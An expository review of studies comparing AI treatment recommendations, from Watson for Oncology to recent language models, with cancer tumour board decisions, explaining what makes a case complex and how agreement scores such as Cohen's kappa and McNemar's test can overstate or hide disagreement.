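# Agreement between AI recommendations and multidisciplinary tumour boards, and why it falls in complex patients

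## Tumour boards, AI recommendations and what makes a case complex

A tumour board is a regular meeting at which specialists from several disciplines review cancer patients' cases and recommend what to do next for each. In Britain and much of Europe it is called a multidisciplinary team meeting, or MDT. For more than a decade, researchers have tested AI systems for cancer care by giving them the facts of a case and checking whether their recommendations match the board's. Many of these studies find closer agreement in routine patients than in complex ones, but some do not.

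In *OpenTumorBoard*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) gathered 611 cases from public YouTube recordings of board meetings. In one condensed example from the paper, a 69-year-old man has Grade Group 2 prostate cancer, the second-lowest of five grades, which appears confined to the gland. His PSA, a blood marker that tends to rise with prostate cancer, has gone from 4.55 to 8.5 and then 9.5. Biopsies that sampled the gland in a fixed pattern found no cancer, but one aimed at a suspicious spot on the MRI found cancer at the right base. A PET scan showed a signal only at that spot. An earlier molecular test estimated his ten-year risk of metastasis at 2.1%.

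A moderator presents the case to the specialists, who have a short summary and a few slides, and asks them questions. The radiologist is satisfied that the scans and biopsy point to one lesion, but warns that finding nothing elsewhere on the PET scan does not prove the cancer is confined to the prostate. The surgeon thinks the patient is suitable for focal therapy, which treats only the affected part of the prostate, preferably within a trial or registry. The medical oncologist thinks watching and waiting was sensible at first, but no longer is because the patient's PSA is rising. Sparing the rest of the gland also matters, in the oncologist's view, because the patient has already had several prostate procedures for benign enlargement. The board decides to offer focal therapy after counselling him about recurrence and the alternatives.

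A tumour board only advises. The patient, who seldom attends, decides afterwards with the treating doctor. *Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, a 2024 review by He, suggests that a board that does not know the patient's preference should list several options. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* (Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians carry out between 64% and 96% of recommendations. In the newest studies it reviews, the patient's preference is the most common reason for departing from one. *Impact of Age and Comorbidities On Therapeutic Decision-making Among Older Patients* (Javier-González, Galli and colleagues, 2025) covers 398 patients aged 65 or over at a Swiss board for gastrointestinal cancer. Of the 71 who did not get what the board had advised, 42 had decided against it themselves.

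Tumour boards can also recommend something other than treatment. In the 290 myeloma cases in *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma*, the board asked for more tests in 27% and advised watching and waiting in 20%.

### Workload and benefits

Boards usually meet weekly or fortnightly, for 45 to 90 minutes according to He. The core members are surgeons, medical and radiation oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and specialist nurses. Time per patient varies widely. In *Validation of the Measure of Case‐Discussion Complexity*, Soukup, Lajmi and colleagues (2026) timed 555 discussions at two boards in a Missouri hospital. These boards choose the cases they discuss, and the average was more than eight minutes for both complex and non-complex cases. Earlier British figures, from a system in which every patient went to the board, gave averages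 from 1 minute 13 seconds for the simplest cases to 4 minutes 32 seconds for the hardest. Preparation takes longer than the discussion, and Schweiger and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of 4.1 hours of each physician's time per board.

In that time, boards hear mostly about the tumour. Soukup and colleagues had observers score the information presented on a scale from 1 to 5. The patient's history and imaging averaged above 4.9, other illnesses (comorbidities) about 2, and the patient's own views about 1.5. At the Swiss board, the written summaries mentioned frailty for 6.5% of older patients and comorbidities for 17.2%. Members may have discussed more than they wrote down, but researchers later work from the written summaries.

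Tumour boards change treatment plans, though estimates of how often range from 10.6% of lung cancer cases in one study to 72.2% in another that Schweiger and colleagues review. Their effect on survival is less certain. Engborg, Hedberg and colleagues (2026), in *Association of multidisciplinary team meetings and survival in gastric cancer patients*, followed 7,813 Swedish patients and found a median survival of 12.0 months in those whom a board had discussed, against 5.9 months in the rest. Much of that gap arose because boards tended not to discuss the older and frailer patients. After adjustment for age, stage, fitness and other factors, mortality was 11% lower in the discussed group. For breast cancer, *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes* reports better survival or less recurrence in 10 of 11 studies. There are few randomised trials, and He points out that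 they are now hard to run because boards have become standard care in many countries. A board's recommendation is therefore a reasonable standard for judging an AI system, but nobody has shown that it is right in each case, and boards sometimes disagree about the same patient.

### The systems that researchers compare with boards

Tumour boards and AI systems both rely on clinical guidelines, in which professional bodies set out the treatment that the evidence supports for a defined group of patients. In *Evidence-based cancer care*, a study of 579 patients at an Austrian hospital, the board's recommendation fully followed the guideline for 78.2% of patients. It departed from the guideline in a major way for 60 patients, most often because of the patient's preference or because the board did not recommend surgery.

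The simplest AI systems are guidelines turned into software. Oncoguide, for example, lays out Dutch guidelines as decision trees. The user enters the stage and the tumour's features and arrives at a treatment. IBM developed a more ambitious system, Watson for Oncology, with oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and its commercial use began in 2015 (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*). It combined software for reading text with knowledge that experts had compiled, mainly from American guidelines and the New York hospital's own practice. Researchers typed in each patient's details, as Yao, Wang and colleagues did for 165 people with advanced lung cancer (2020, *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*). Watson then sorted the possible treatments into "Recommended",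 "For consideration" and "Not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*).

A patient could therefore have several acceptable treatments on Watson's list, and a study's result depends partly on how many of them it counts as agreement. Watson's recommendations could also go out of date. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) describe how South Korea began to reimburse biologic drugs for bowel cancer while earlier versions of Watson still recommended the older chemotherapy. Of the 59 studies in their review, 26 concern Watson, and the results of those 26 varied widely between countries and tumour types.

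A researcher gives a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, a written case summary and an instruction, and the model writes a recommendation. It is not limited to a fixed list of answers, which helps with unusual patients but also means it can recommend something plausible and wrong. Wu and colleagues note that the wording of the instruction changes the quality of the answer, so two studies of the same model may not be testing quite the same thing. The summary matters at least as much. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* treats summarising the case, generating options and predicting the meeting's outcome as separate tasks, and a model given a doctor's summary does not have to do the first.

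A model's training data may be out of date or reflect another country's practice. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds the relevant guideline passages and gives them to the model along with the case. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* argues for a fixed set of reference documents instead of open web search, and for case forms with mandatory fields. Retrieval also complicates comparisons between models. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, a general-purpose model had access to guidelines and a medical model did not, so any difference between them could come from the model or from the guidelines.

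Some developers imitate the tumour board meeting itself. Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System*, assign seven roles to language models: oncologist, radiologist, nurse, psychologist, patient advocate, nutritionist and rehabilitation therapist. The panel has no surgeon or pathologist, although tumour boards normally include both. In *TumorBoard* (2026), a system for brain tumours, each "specialist" model reads only part of the record, a safety component applies fixed rules, and a "chair" model writes the final answer. The paper acknowledges that several models can repeat the same mistake, in which case their agreement adds no independent evidence. Human radiologists and surgeons at least have different training.

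### Five senses of "complex"

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) lists what a treatment plan has to account for: the cancer's stage, the tumour's biology, the patient's condition, earlier treatments, local resources and changing guidelines. A case can be complex in only one of these respects, yet studies often put all complex cases into a single group.

Formal measures of complexity also, in a way, combine different kinds of difficulty. The Measure of Case-Discussion Complexity (MeDiC), which Soukup and colleagues used in Missouri, has 26 items with weights from 1 to 4, and a total of 7 or more counts as very high complexity. An invasive cancer (2 points) of a rare type (4) with an uncertain diagnosis (1) scores 7. An invasive cancer (2) in someone with serious heart disease (3) and an earlier cancer (1) that needed treatment (1) also scores 7. The total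 is useful for deciding who gets time at a meeting, but it doesn't show that the first patient needs a better diagnosis and the second may need a gentler treatment. It is therefore useful to distinguish five senses of "complex".

A case can be complex because no guideline clearly applies. For example, a woman of 50 might be diagnosed with early bowel cancer and early breast cancer in the same month. Both cancers are common and have detailed guidelines, but neither guideline covers which to treat first. Her tests are complete and she is fit enough for any of the treatments, so the only difficulty is that there isn't enough evidence to decide the order.

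When a patient is frail or has other illnesses, the position is often reversed. For a man of 84 with colon cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, the guideline clearly recommends surgery, then chemotherapy. But he also has heart failure and gets breathless crossing a room, so the standard treatment might do him more harm than the cancer. Clinicians summarise how well a patient functions day to day with a performance status score. On the common ECOG scale, 0 means fully active, 1 limited only in strenuous activity, 2 up and about for more than half the day but unable to work, 3 in a bed or chair for more than half the day, and 4 completely disabled. Among the Swedish gastric cancer patients, those who scored 3 died at nearly three times the rate of those who scored 0, after adjustment for age, stage and treatment recommendation. The score is still crude, because two people with the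 same score may have quite different heart and kidney function.

Rare tumours are hard mainly because few people have seen many of them. He names Merkel cell carcinoma, an uncommon skin cancer, and sarcoma as cancers for which a board discussion may be especially useful. A small Merkel cell tumour in a healthy 60-year-old is complex only because it is rare, even though guidelines for it exist and the diagnosis may be certain.

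Many earlier treatments can also make a case hard, because each may have ruled out an option. A second patient in Li and colleagues' recordings also had prostate cancer, a common cancer, and the first proposal was to irradiate the area where the prostate had been. Then the radiation oncologist noticed that the area had already received a radiation dose of 71.8 gray. The board dropped the plan and chose surveillance, with further action to depend on how fast the patient's PSA rose.

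That case also had incomplete data until somebody spotted the old dose. Missing information can be the only problem, as when a fit patient with lung cancer is still waiting for a test for mutations in the EGFR gene, which determine whether certain targeted drugs will work. The guideline covers either result, so the case becomes simple once the result arrives. Data may also conflict. The man with the rising PSA had a common tumour and no earlier cancer treatment, but one biopsy was positive while others were negative, and a molecular test was reassuring even though his PSA was climbing. A board can ask about missing or conflicting data during the meeting, which the systems that Wu and colleagues reviewed could not do. In one series of Oncoguide cases, the researchers had to exclude 16.6% for lack of information.

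The five senses of "complex" overlap in practice. Javier-González and colleagues note that trials often exclude older people with other illnesses, so there tends to be less evidence for treating frail patients. The different kinds of complexity still need different remedies, since a laboratory result can resolve a missing mutation test but does nothing for heart failure.

### Defer, override, escalate

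When an AI recommendation differs from what the clinicians had in mind, they can defer (adopt the AI's recommendation), override (proceed against it), or escalate (get more information or a wider review before deciding).

Clinicians may defer to a system on only part of a plan. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a board made its own decision on each of 17 patients before reading the output of two language models. In one case, it then adopted a model's suggestion for a follow-up examination that nobody had yet carried out. An oncologist would override the system by leaving out chemotherapy for the 84-year-old with heart failure when the system recommends it based on the stage of his tumour. If a system proposes radiotherapy for a man whose old treatment records have not arrived, the obvious response is to escalate by sending for the records.

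Health services were sorting patients this way before language models arrived. In 2020 NHS England published a framework under which straightforward cases follow agreed standards of care and complex ones go to the full meeting. Al-Hammouri, Almeida-Magana and colleagues (2024) describe one version in *Implementation of streamlining measures in selecting and prioritising complex cases*. The meeting's lead, its coordinator, a radiologist and a pathologist review every case first and decide its route. The framework did not settle what counts as complex, and research cited in the paper found that each profession on the board has its own view.

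Escalation also takes time. Schweiger and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of cases had to be presented again because information was incomplete. A paper by He notes that some liver cancers progress so fast between the meeting and the start of treatment that the recommended therapy no longer suits the patient.

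## How agreement is scored and what the score can hide

Most comparisons of an AI system with a tumour board report percentage agreement, the share of cases in which the two recommendations match. Researchers must first decide what counts as a match. Suppose a board recommends chemotherapy and then surgery for a man with stomach cancer, and the AI recommends the same sequence with different drugs. A researcher could score that as a match, half a match or a failure. Any of these rules is defensible if the researcher chose it before seeing the answers, but they give different percentages for the same recommendations.

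### The question and the categories

A treatment plan answers several questions, and agreement can be high on one and low on another. Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology*, compared ChatGPT-5 with a board in Athens on 599 cases. The two agreed on the cancer's stage in 77.1% of cases, on surgery in 89.5%, on whether to give further treatment in 89.5%, on chemotherapy in 91.8% and on targeted drugs in 93.2%. The paper could have reported any of these as its main result, but none is the share of patients whose whole plan matched. The share with a disagreement on at least one of the four treatment questions could be anywhere from 10.5%, if the disagreements overlapped as much as possible, to 36%, if no patient had more than one.

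Measured agreement also depends on how specific a match has to be. *ChatGPT's Gastrointestinal Tumor Board Tango* (Aghamaliyev, Karimbayli and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, on cases from a board in Munich and scored the same answers in two ways. When only the strategy had to match, such as surgery first or chemotherapy first, the model agreed with the board in 77 of 93 cases (83%). When the exact treatment also had to match, agreement fell to 61 of 93 (65%). Where the board had recommended surgery, agreement was 90% under both rules because there was little more to specify. Most of the drop came from patients who needed chemotherapy, for whom the model often got the strategy right without naming the right drugs.

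The researchers also chose to score only 93 of their 115 cases. They dropped the 22 in which the model gave general information about the disease instead of advice about the patient. A board that asked for a recommendation would probably not consider such an answer a success. If those 22 count as failures, agreement is 67% on strategy and 53% on exact treatment. The researchers had selected the 115 cases from 448 patients and had excluded anyone with a complicated cancer history.

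In a much newer study, *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement. A model labelled ChatGPT-5.2 agreed with a Chinese pancreatic cancer board in 119 of 125 cases, or 95.2%. They scored agreement on five broad categories of initial management, not on the choice of drugs, the dose or the order of treatments. How far a pancreatic cancer has spread largely determines the broad category. Surgeons do not usually remove a pancreatic tumour that has already spread to other organs, for example, and agreement was 100% in the 22 patients with such spread. Much of the difficulty in treating those patients lies in choosing the drugs, so a more detailed score might have made them the hardest group instead of one of the easiest. Liu and colleagues did not test a simple decision tree on the same cases, so the model may have relied only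 on the stage of the cancer. They describe 95.2% as an upper bound.

Their 125 cases also came from a pool of 269. The researchers analysed only previously untreated patients with complete data, and did not record why they excluded each of the other 144. Agreement across all 269 would have been 44% if the model had disagreed with the board on every excluded case, and 98% if it had agreed on every one. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure is probably below 95.2%, because the excluded cases may well have been more ambiguous. None of the 125 patients had an ECOG score above 1. The study therefore includes almost none of the complexity that comes from poor performance status, earlier treatment or missing data.

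Sometimes the scoring categories omit an answer that boards often give, such as a request for more diagnostic tests. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* (Gehrisch, Kirkgöz and colleagues, 2026) included a category for more tests alongside three kinds of treatment. Overall agreement was 73.3% in 45 patients, but the model agreed with the board in only three of the six cases where the board recommended more tests. In seven of the 12 disagreements, either the board or the model recommended more tests while the other recommended treatment. A study with only treatment categories cannot record that kind of disagreement, and has to leave such patients out or force them into a treatment category.

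### Partial matches

Some studies give a middle score to recommendations that share the main strategy but differ in a component. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, for example, distinguishes major components, which include surgery, drug treatment, radiotherapy and further diagnostic work-up, from minor ones, which include the class of drugs, the order of treatments and how long they last. Recommendations are fully concordant if all of these match. If only minor components differ, it is a minor deviation, which corresponds to partial concordance, and if any major component differs, it is a major deviation.

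The researchers compared the model's answers for 30 patients with German guidelines and found 21 full matches, four minor deviations and five major ones. They counted both kinds of deviation as discordance, so agreement was 70%. It would have been 83% if they had counted minor deviations as agreement, and 77% if they had given each one half a point.

Other studies score agreement more leniently. Aghamaliyev and colleagues accepted answers that closely resembled the board's. Pergialiotis and colleagues did not record differences in the drug regimen, the number of chemotherapy cycles or the follow-up, so their 91.8% for chemotherapy measures only agreement on whether to give it. Much of the gap between that figure and the 70% from the German study could come from the scoring rules, so the gap does not show that one model was better.

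### Graders and blinding

Boards and language models both write their recommendations in free text, so someone has to read the two and decide whether they match. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies published between 2023 and November 2025. They found that agreement seems to fall as cases get harder, and they also audited how the studies were done. Only eight studies had blinded the graders to whether a recommendation came from the AI or the board, and another 14 stated that they had not. The reviewers devised the audit checklist themselves and nobody has validated it, but counting which studies reported blinding takes less judgement than assigning most quality scores.

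Blinding matters because many recommendations are vague. If a model writes "consider systemic therapy" and the board chose a specific drug, a grader who knows the board's decision can read that drug into the model's answer. A grader who distrusts AI can instead count the same answer as a disagreement. In the pancreatic study by Liu and colleagues, three specialists could see the board's decision while rating how well the model's answers agreed with it. The researchers warn that this may have influenced the specialists' other ratings as well. Even so, the average agreement rating was 3.85 out of 5, which is less favourable than the 95.2% figure.

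Removing the label may not be enough to hide the source, because a language model's answer can differ from a board's minutes in length and style. *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale* (2024), the groundwork for a planned trial in urological cancer, puts both into one standard format. Two specialists then score each recommendation, and a third settles any differences. To measure how well the specialists agreed with each other, the paper counted scores within one point on a five-point scale as agreement, which makes the graders look more consistent than an exact comparison would. A panel of its authors also voted to let the AI score up to 0.15 below the board, on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and still count as no worse. The vote came after a pilot on 40 invented cases had given the board an average of 0.99 and the model 0.90.

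The graders' specialties can also affect the result. In Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026), *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, two blinded medical oncologists scored recommendations for 242 women with gynaecological cancer. A surgeon might have disagreed with them about which patients to operate on. Some newer benchmarks use another language model as the grader, which saves time but adds a second system to validate.

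### Asking more than once

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because its software usually picks words partly at random. Konzmann and colleagues audited 31 studies and found that only nine repeated their questions and only three fully reported the settings, such as the "temperature", that control how much the answers vary.

The studies that do repeat their questions get very different results. Asoglu and colleagues entered each case three times on the same day, and the core recommendations were identical in only 37.2% of cases. Tini, Novi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, asked GPT-4 about 101 patients with brain tumours, repeated every question after 30 days, and got the same answer for 100 of them.

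The models differed, but the scoring probably explains much of this gap. Tini and colleagues checked only whether the model recommended radiotherapy. Asoglu and colleagues could count a case as inconsistent because of a change in drug treatment, surgery, radiotherapy or genetic testing, and drug treatment varied most often. A yes/no answer can stay the same while the details behind it change, so coarse scoring raises consistency just as it raises agreement with the board.

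Researchers who ask a model the same question several times must decide how to combine the answers. Aghamaliyev and colleagues asked at least three times and counted a case as a failure if one answer differed significantly from the others. The German guideline study took a majority vote. Suppose a model gives the board's treatment in exactly two of three attempts for each of 100 patients. Agreement would be 100% by majority vote, 0% under the stricter rule, and about 67% with a single attempt per patient. A majority-vote score can therefore overstate how reliable the answer is for a clinician who asks only once. The German study separately reports how consistent the answers were, and all three had the same result in 61 of 90 combinations of patient and guideline.

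### Agreement by chance and Cohen's kappa

Two sources can agree often just because they both favour the same answer. In the 17 cases from *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the board recommended curative treatment for 15 patients. A program that always answered "curative" would have agreed with the board 88% of the time. One of the two language models agreed 94% of the time, which is only one patient better, and the other agreed 59% of the time.

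Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for this. It compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The fraction divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Two invented sets of 100 cases show how the scoring works. In each case, the board and the AI answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether to give chemotherapy.

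| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 45 | 85 |
| Both answer no | 45 | 5 |
| Only the AI answers yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the board answers yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the balanced set, the board and the AI each answer yes in 50 cases and no in 50. If they gave those answers without regard to the patient, both would answer yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both would answer no in another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

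In the lopsided set, each answers yes in 90 cases and no in 10. By chance, both would answer yes in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and no in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree in 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

The lower kappa is defensible even though the AI disagrees with the board about ten patients in each set. In the lopsided set, the board answered no for only ten patients, and the AI matched it on just five of them. If the question is whether to give chemotherapy, the AI would have treated half the patients the board wanted to spare, which the 90% figure doesn't show.

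The same thing happens with real data. Pergialiotis and colleagues found slightly higher agreement on targeted drugs than on chemotherapy (93.2% against 91.8%), but a much lower kappa (0.56 against 0.73). These figures imply that chance agreement was about 85% for targeted drugs and 70% for chemotherapy. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a more extreme case, in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all the shared answers were yes, and 0.77 after the authors rebalanced the data without changing the agreement.

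Kappas from two studies are hard to compare unless the patients' treatments were similarly mixed. Statisticians have proposed alternatives, including the AC1 index. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, AC1 stays close to the observed percentage agreement when all the shared answers are the same, while kappa can turn negative even if agreement is high. But AC1 also gives a good score to a system that never recognises the less common answer. Publishing the full table of counts would be more useful, because readers could then calculate whichever measure they prefer. A kappa of 1 is not a realistic target, since two boards may also disagree about the same patient.

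Sometimes a reported kappa lacks the correction for chance agreement that a reader would expect. The German guideline study reports kappas identical to its percentages, on the grounds that chance agreement is close to zero when there are many possible treatments and few patients. This is true only if the recommendations are spread across those treatments. If most recommendations are for one of two treatments, chance agreement can be high even when many others are possible.

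Asoglu and colleagues report low kappas of 0.26 and 0.33 between the board and the AI, but these appear to compare graders' scores for how appropriate each recommendation was, from 1 to 5, rather than the treatments themselves. If the board recommended surgery and the AI recommended radiotherapy, that would count as agreement as long as a grader thought both entirely appropriate. It would count as disagreement if both recommended surgery but the AI lost a point for leaving out a genetic test. These kappas shouldn't be compared with those of Pergialiotis and colleagues, even though both studies tested ChatGPT-5 on gynaecological cancer.

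### Which patients, and how serious

Kappa can still be fairly high when a system misses an entire group of patients. Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology*, had Llama 3.3, an openly available model, choose between surgery, palliative treatment and neoadjuvant chemotherapy, which is given before a possible operation. With the two best sets of instructions, it matched the board in 33 of 42 cases (78.6%) but missed all seven patients for whom the board had chosen neoadjuvant chemotherapy. With one of those sets, it assigned two of the seven to immediate surgery and five to palliative care, even though the board was still aiming for a cure. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.60, on the border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement by the usual labels.

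Researchers can catch a failure like this only by looking at each category separately, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises for kappa. When Mergen and colleagues added worked examples to the instructions, the model identified all three neoadjuvant patients in a smaller test set of 30. But it also put many other patients in that category, and overall agreement fell to 56.7%. Neither version would be safe to follow, and anyone choosing between them by overall agreement would pick the one that never recommends neoadjuvant chemotherapy.

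The number of disagreements is also a poor guide to how much harm they could do. One system might differ from the board in ten of 100 cases, always over the date of a follow-up scan, while another differs in only three but each time omits an operation that could have cured the patient. The second system agrees with the board more often (97% against 90%) but is far more dangerous to follow. Only four of the 31 studies in the audit by Konzmann and colleagues systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically significant ones. In the others, a small change of dose and the wrong kind of treatment could both count as "discordant".

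Sorting disagreements into minor and major deviations helps, but it measures how far two plans differ, which is not quite the same as how much harm the patient could suffer. Tini and colleagues describe two disagreements that would both be major. In one, GPT-4 did not recommend radiotherapy after surgery for a patient with newly diagnosed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, although the guideline clearly called for it. Following that advice could have shortened the patient's life. In the other, it recommended radiotherapy for a frail 80-year-old with an incidentally discovered meningioma, a usually slow-growing tumour. The board preferred to watch and wait, and following the AI would have exposed the patient to side effects for little likely benefit. A useful severity grade would assume that the board was right, which is a separate question, and describe what could happen to each patient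 if the clinicians followed the AI.

### The direction of disagreement

These examples also differ in direction, since the AI undertreated one patient and overtreated the other. Percentage agreement doesn't distinguish undertreatment from overtreatment, and kappa barely does. Suppose only the AI answered yes in all ten disagreements in the balanced set above. It would be recommending more treatment than the board every time they differed, but agreement would still be 90% and kappa would still round to 0.80.

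McNemar's test is designed to detect this. It ignores the cases in which the two agree and asks whether the disagreements are split more unevenly than chance would explain. If b is the number of cases in which only the AI recommends treatment, and c the number in which only the board does, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

An even split gives 0, and the more lopsided the split, the larger the result. Tini and colleagues found 24 disagreements between GPT-4 and the board. In 18 of them only the AI recommended radiotherapy, and in six only the board did. The statistic is (18 − 6)² / 24 = 6, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.014. If the AI had no leaning in either direction, a split at least this uneven would turn up about once in 70 such studies. (The paper also gives a kappa of 0.61 for this comparison, but with yes/no answers and disagreements split 18 to 6, kappa cannot be higher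 than about 0.53. The counts are the safer figures to use.)

Whether an AI system appears to "overtreat" depends on whether it is compared with a board or a guideline, so a claim of overtreatment is incomplete unless the standard is given. Tini and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the guideline in the 61 cases that had a clear one, and the bias was reversed. In all 14 disagreements, the guideline recommended radiotherapy and the AI did not. The board, too, often left out radiotherapy that the guideline recommended.

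Different models can also tend towards opposite errors on the same task. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compares several models on whether to admit patients to hospital, using records of 39,375 emergency visits. Two models wrongly admitted three to five times as many patients as they wrongly sent home, while a version of GPT-5 mostly made the opposite mistake. With so many visits, even a slight imbalance would be statistically significant, so the ratio of the two errors is more informative than the p-value.

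Tumour board studies usually have too few cases to show whether disagreements lean in one direction. Liu and colleagues had only six disagreements among their 125 patients, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time. In the German guideline study, the major deviations included six answers that recommended too much treatment and six that recommended too little. This even split doesn't suggest a bias, but the numbers are too small to rule one out. An even split can also hide opposite biases, for example if a system overtreats frail patients and undertreats fit ones, so researchers need to test the direction separately in each group.

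## Comparisons with past board decisions

Researchers usually test an AI system against a tumour board on cases the board has already decided, giving the system each patient's details as they stood before the meeting. This puts no patient at risk, and one hospital can supply a few hundred cases. Of the 31 language-model studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used this method.

Studies that use past board decisions compare an old decision with a new AI recommendation. If the standard treatment changed in between, the two can disagree even though each was sensible when it was made. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that predates language models, is an early example of how much this can matter.

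### Watson for Oncology

*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018) compares Watson with the board at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, on 638 patients with breast cancer. Watson's advice initially matched the board's decision for 73% of them. The board then reviewed the disputed cases again, without seeing Watson's answers, and agreement rose to about 90%. The increase came from changes in the board's decisions, which now took into account treatments and guidelines that had changed since some of the original decisions.

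The second review also biased the result towards agreement. The board reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so the review could only increase agreement. If the board had also reviewed the cases where it agreed with Watson, it might have changed its mind about some of those too.

The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016*, a news report on the study's first presentation, gives 90% agreement overall, but nearly 80% for patients without metastases and only 45% for those with them. The overall figure cannot be higher than both subgroup figures, so the subgroup figures must come from a different comparison. They would average about 73% if a fifth of the patients had metastases, which suggests that they describe the board's original decisions. In that case, some of the much lower agreement in metastatic disease may reflect how quickly its treatment was changing.

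Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies, including the one from Manipal. Agreement was 81.5% among 1,807 patients when a treatment counted as a match if Watson listed it as either "Recommended" or "For consideration". (The same paper's counts by stage add up to 84.2%.) When only "Recommended" counted, agreement was 52.7% among all 2,463 patients. Under the more generous rule, the results by stage were as follows:

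| Cancer | Patients | Agreement in stages I–III | Agreement in stage IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 890 | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Colorectal | 398 | 91.2% | 74.8% |
| Stomach | 107 | 68.8% | 41.9% |
| Lung | 374 | 63.0% | 90.8% |

The Manipal patients make up most of the breast cancer row, where the gap between early and metastatic disease is nine percentage points instead of 35. The gap is reversed in lung cancer, but neither that difference nor the one for stomach cancer is statistically significant. When all the cancers were combined, Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between stages I–III and stage IV.

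A Korean study of lung cancer also suggests that agreement is not necessarily lowest at stage IV. Watson's recommendations agreed with the board's decisions in over 92% of cases overall but in only about 80% at stage III. A plausible reason is that surgery, radiotherapy and drugs are all options at stage III, whereas most patients with stage IV disease receive drugs.

Local practice also affected agreement. Yao and colleagues compared Watson with the treatment that Chinese lung cancer patients actually received and found agreement in 73.3% of cases before allowing for local alternatives such as icotinib, a drug developed in China. *Can AI technology augment tumor board treatment decisions* (2018) attributes some of the disagreements over stage II colon cancer to prescribing habits. The board and Watson had different age limits for oxaliplatin, a drug that makes chemotherapy stronger and more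 toxic. They also differed over capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet, for tumours with high microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Agreement was 71.4% for tumours with high instability and 94.5% for those with low instability.

A system trained on a board's past decisions can learn to reproduce them. Oehring and colleagues' review includes one such system for breast cancer. Under the broader of two definitions of a chemotherapy recommendation, it correctly identified 93% of the patients for whom the board had recommended chemotherapy and 89% of those for whom it had not. The corresponding figures for the American guideline were 97% and 12%, so following it would have meant recommending chemotherapy for 88% of the patients for whom the board had not. The figures for the European guideline were 55% and 78%. The system's close agreement with the board shows that it learned that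 board's practice, which may or may not be right for another hospital.

### Age and frailty

Watson's successors are language models, and the most informative studies of them compare different groups of patients at the same hospital. The model, instructions, board and scoring rule are the same for every patient, so none of these can explain lower agreement in one group on its own.

*Concordance of ChatGPT artificial intelligence decision-making in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (Chatziisaak, Burri and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4's recommendations with the board's decisions for 100 consecutive patients with newly diagnosed bowel cancer at a Swiss hospital. Before treatment, the recommendations fully agreed with the board's decisions in 71 of 98 cases (72.5%), partly agreed in 10 and disagreed in 17. The patients' mean age was 77.6 in the cases of disagreement and 67.8 in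 the cases of full agreement.

They were also in worse general health. Anaesthetists grade this with the ASA score, on which II means mild illness, III severe illness and IV illness that constantly threatens life. GPT-4's recommendations fully agreed with the board's for 82% of patients with a score of II and 69% of those with III, but disagreed for all four patients with IV.

Patients who were over 77 or had an ASA score of III or more accounted for 15 of the 17 disagreements. The other two were among the remaining 47 patients. Full agreement was 61% in the older or sicker group and 85% in the rest.

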